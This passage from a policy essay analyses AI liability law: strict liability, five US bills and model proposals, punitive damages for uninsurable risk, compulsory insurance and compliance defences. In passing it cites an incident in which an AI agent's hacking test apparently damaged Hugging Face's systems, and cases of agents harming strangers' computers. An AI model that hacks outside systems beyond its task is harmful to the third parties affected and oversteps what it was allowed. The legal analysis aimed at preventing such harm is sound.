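This is the most distinctive argument for strict liability, since better access to evidence wouldn't solve the problem. The usual objection is that strict liability would discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. This effect is clearest with open models. Suppose publishing a model's weights would be worth $500 million to the people who use it but would earn the developer only $20 million, and the expected harm is $50 million. Society would gain $450 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $30 million, so it wouldn't publish them.

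Kahn lists a reduction in open development among the drawbacks of strict liability. Supporters can reply that a developer should be especially cautious about publishing a model it can't recall. They can also propose limiting strict liability to severe harm, as the Future of Life Institute does, or having the government subsidise open models with large public benefits. A subsidy would preserve the incentive to prevent harm, but officials would have to decide which models deserved it.

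Another difficulty is that some AI models help both attackers and defenders. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, analyses this problem mathematically in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In his analysis, compensation weakens potential targets' defences, which raises attackers' profits. Liability also raises the price of the AI model, which excludes some productive users. Where one company dominates and access to the model for cybersecurity is fixed, partial liability can be best, but full liability never is if the model is worth supplying. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that legislators should be wary of a single rule for every kind of harm.

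#### The developer can pay

Strict liability gives a victim a claim, but a claim against a bankrupt developer may be worth little. Strict liability can also lead a developer with too little money to pay full damages to take less care than it would under negligence law.

The developer in the earlier example has $2 billion, and its model might do $10 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. The example assumes that victims always sue. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing. It would spend $50 million to avoid an expected payment of 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million, so it takes the precaution.

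This depends on whether a court can identify the missing precaution, which the second premise gives some reason to doubt. Still, a legislature that adopts strict liability for the largest accidents needs to make sure developers can pay, perhaps through insurance.

#### Money can repair the harm

Money cannot undo some harms, such as the deaths of patients while a hospital's computers are down. A supporter of strict liability can reply that negligence law also compensates victims with money, and that the main purpose of liability is to make developers careful beforehand. This reply is fair when the developer can afford the damages, but not for the worst disasters.

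These premises fit best when an internal agent damages a stranger's computer. The developer controls the whole activity, the victim can do little to avoid or investigate the harm, and a large company can afford to pay. Yet the most detailed proposal for strict liability would apply it only to catastrophes.

### Five proposals compared

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick, immunity in return for audits and disclosure a carrot, and compensation without inquiry into fault a net. Four of the proposals below rely mainly on liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act offers conditional immunity.

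| Proposal | Fault required | Who may sue | Harm covered | Protection for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | None | Third parties | Harm by developers' AI agents | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Recklessness, as Hawley described it | Civil claimants; prosecutors could bring criminal charges | Hacking by AI agents | Reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026; not law |
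| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Negligence or breach of warranty, or none if the product is defective and unreasonably dangerous | Individuals, groups, and federal and state attorneys general | Harm from AI systems, treated as products | No exemption for following set steps, since the bill prescribes none | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |
| Model bill (Future of Life Institute) | None | Victims, including in class actions, and attorneys general | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Deployers and users are exempt, but developers are not | Template for legislators, published in July 2026 |
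| RISE Act (Lummis) | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, if the developer qualifies for immunity | The bill restricts claims and creates no new ones | Errors when professionals use AI in their work | Immunity for developers that publish information about their models | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025; not law |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the three Senate bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

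The CLAIM Act (in full, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to Targeted News Service) would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It responds most directly to the gap that Weil describes. Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI was careless in July, but it could recover the cost of an investigation and new security only if the law covered those losses.

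A victim would have to prove more under Hawley and Murphy's bill. Roll Call reported that Hawley wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as covering both civil and criminal liability. Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A court might find OpenAI's staff careless for letting the hacking test continue on 27 June, but the staff could answer that they had considered the danger and misjudged it, which isn't usually reckless.

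Stanciuc instead describes the test as whether the developer failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. That is closer to negligence and would be easier for Hugging Face to meet. A high threshold makes sense for criminal penalties, because a person shouldn't go to prison for an honest misjudgement. It is harder to justify for compensation, because the victim's loss is the same whether or not the misjudgement was honest.

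The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would mostly turn familiar product liability into federal law. It would let Ana argue that her assistant was a defective product without first establishing that software is a product. A deployer that substantially modified a system could also be liable, which would help Clara. The Act also includes a section on unconscionable limits to liability and would require foreign developers to register an agent in the United States. Registration would make a foreign company easier to sue but wouldn't give a court power over the company's assets abroad.

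The lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law (2025) criticises the bill's drafters for relying on findings that seem to refer to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. That is a reason to doubt the findings, though legislators don't normally have to wait for a verdict before changing the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* finds a similar mixture of negligence, strict liability and warranty claims in Senator Blackburn's draft, which would also override state AI regulation.

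The Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophes caused by models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its proposal counts harm over any 12 months as well as in a single event, so it could cover scattered medical injuries that California's definition leaves out. But a faulty assistant that seriously injured four people a month would injure 48 in a year, far short of the 500 required. Below that threshold, victims would keep their ordinary claims, and a companion bill would treat frontier models as products (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

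For a model with published weights, the developer would be strictly liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, so a court would still have to judge what the developer could have expected. The Institute would also cancel contracts that make a deployer cover the developer's losses. This would protect small companies from bills they can't pay, but together with the exemption for deployers, it would give a developer more reason to keep its best models for its own services.

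Under the RISE Act, a doctor who relies on an AI tool would remain responsible to the patient, while the developer could escape liability. NBC News quotes Lummis's office as saying that developers face "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools". A doctor can catch some of a tool's mistakes, so it is reasonable to give the doctor part of the responsibility. But only the developer is likely to find a hidden fault that affects thousands of doctors. The immunity would not affect Ana, who used the assistant without a doctor.

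A no-fault fund would help her more quickly than any of these bills would. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as models. A fund can pay victims without a trial about the developer's conduct, but it does little to improve safety if careless developers contribute the same as careful ones. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should support AI companies as they support vaccine makers, because AI doesn't always provide a comparable public benefit.

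### Making smaller accidents pay for larger risks

A lawsuit after a catastrophe may be useless, because the developer could be bankrupt or the courts no longer working. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes to collect some of the money earlier. If a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger disaster that nobody could insure or pay for, the court would add punitive damages that reflect that risk, on top of the victim's compensation.

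Suppose a developer releases an agent with a weakness that creates a 1% chance of $20 million in damage to a hospital network and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack on the power grid that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of the grid attack is $10 million, but the developer could never pay the full $1 trillion if it happened.

The hospital accident then happens. To make the developer bear the cost of the larger risk, the court divides that expected cost by the chance of the smaller accident:

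$10 million ÷ 1% = $1 billion

The developer pays this $1 billion on top of the $20 million in compensation. Before release, its expected payment for such an accident was therefore 1% of $1.02 billion, or $10.2 million. With compensation alone, it would have been $200,000. If a $3 million safeguard would halve both risks, installing it would reduce the developer's expected payment by $5.1 million, compared with $100,000 under compensation alone.

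The scheme works only if smaller accidents are much more likely than the catastrophe and have similar causes. If the chance of the hospital accident were one in 10,000, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which the developer probably couldn't pay either. And if the two accidents had different causes, the developer might prevent the hospital accident without fixing the weakness that threatened the grid.

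Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. A jury would award $10 billion if it put the risk to the grid at one in 10,000, but $100 million if it put the risk at one in a million. Honest experts could disagree by that much. Weil's approach is still better than treating the risk as zero, but a legislature might do well to appoint a technical panel to make the estimate.

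Judges usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's scheme needs a change in the law. In 2003 the US Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. A state could argue that the award measures a real risk to the public, but the Court might not agree.

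Awards this large would also make developers more reluctant to disclose near misses, so legislators would need to make hiding one more expensive still.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could compensate victims when a developer doesn't have the money to. It could also make the developer more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

Suppose a developer with $100 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $100 million, so the safeguard saves it $500,000 on average and it won't install it. Suppose the law then requires the developer to insure for the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. If the insurer checks for the safeguard and offers the discount, the developer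 installs it. If the insurer charges $10 million either way, the insurance only spreads the cost of accidents, and the developer has even less reason to install the safeguard than before because the insurer will pay for any accident.

Economists call this reduction in care "moral hazard". Insurers can counter it by making customers pay part of each claim, inspecting their work, or refusing to cover those that ignore basic precautions. Some insurers pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But others have cut prices to win customers, or encouraged them to comply only superficially and hide information that could be used in court.

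*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), by Cristian Trout, examines when the good effects of insurance outweigh the bad. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but stands to gain from compulsory insurance. He finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety when an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who aren't the insured company's customers. Those people, such as someone whose power goes out, can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can.

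Trout thinks insurers could reduce several problems in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. One company's safety research also benefits its rivals, so each company does too little of it. One terrible accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, but the developer that took the risk would bear only part of that damage.

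Making every AI company buy ordinary insurance would not solve these problems. Trout prefers to require only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, a specialised insurer that they own together. With only one insurer, developers couldn't shop around for the least scrutiny. They would also have a reason to watch each other, since they would share the losses. The law would bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, because the money would never leave the corporate group.

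A mutual insurer for frontier AI would have few members. In the United States, each nuclear site must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. If five AI developers split the same amount equally, each would owe $3.2 billion. The richest companies might be able to pay that, but $16 billion would still leave most of a $1 trillion disaster uncovered. Tran notes that governments often have to act as insurer of last resort for losses on this scale.

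The insurer would also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium. It could instead study near misses, test the models and compare developers' precautions. Even a rough premium would be useful if it fell when a developer improved its security, but a badly wrong one could reward the wrong precautions. Such a mistake would be harder to notice if one insurer controlled the market.

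Compulsory insurance needs liability to go with it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. Trout finds that insurance works best with liability that doesn't depend on fault, or that falls on one party alone, because the insurer then knows which company to supervise. The punitive damages Weil proposes are harder to combine with compulsory insurance, since some American states don't let insurers cover them.

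The insurance available today mainly covers smaller losses. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from chatbots that make mistakes or perform badly, through a start-up called Armilla. Other insurers have been withdrawing from AI cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for some kinds of business liability policy. A company with an older general policy may therefore lose its AI cover when it renews. Trout notes that policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks he thinks a mutual should cover.

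### Whether obeying the rules should protect a developer

American courts usually treat a safety rule as a minimum, so breaking it can be enough to show carelessness, but obeying it is not a complete defence. Legislators sometimes give more protection to those who comply. From 1996, Michigan protected drug makers from most injury claims if the FDA had approved the drug, but it repealed that protection in 2023.

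Making compliance a complete defence gives developers certainty and a strong reason to comply, but less reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a required test costs $1 million, and passing it removes all liability. A further $2 million safeguard would prevent an average of $10 million of harm, but a developer that has passed the test would save nothing in damages by adding it. If passing were only a minimum and the developer could still be liable, it would save up to $10 million in damages by adding the safeguard, and would probably do so.

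The case for a defence is stronger if a competent authority has examined the particular danger. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state claims about a medical device's safety, mainly because of the wording of the statute on devices. The next year it allowed a claim over a drug with an approved label, because the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA and remained responsible for the label after approval. An AI developer is in much the same position as the drug maker, because it can change a hosted model and warn its users at any time.

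A safety plan that the developer wrote itself, as under SB 53, is a poor basis for a defence because the company could reduce its liability by promising less. Immunity in return for publishing information, as in the RISE Act, is better because the public at least learns something. But publishing a fault doesn't repair it, and the people it injures lose their claims.

Under full strict liability, a developer must compensate the people its system harms whether or not it followed the rules. A careful developer can reasonably complain that this treats it the same as a reckless one, although the careful developer should cause fewer accidents and so pay less over time. Legislators could also reward care, for example with lower fines or protection from punitive damages, and insurers could charge careful developers less.

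A limited defence to claims that depend on fault would be reasonable. It would protect a developer only against claims about a danger that an independent authority had examined in the same version of the model, and only until the developer had reason to think the authority was wrong. If a regulator had tested the assistant's advice about blood thinners and approved it, Ana could not claim that the developer's testing was careless. Ben could still sue the developer for ignoring weeks of complaints before his stroke. Ana did nothing to deserve her loss, so a legislature that took away her claim should compensate her from a no-fault fund, with developers contributing according to their safety records.
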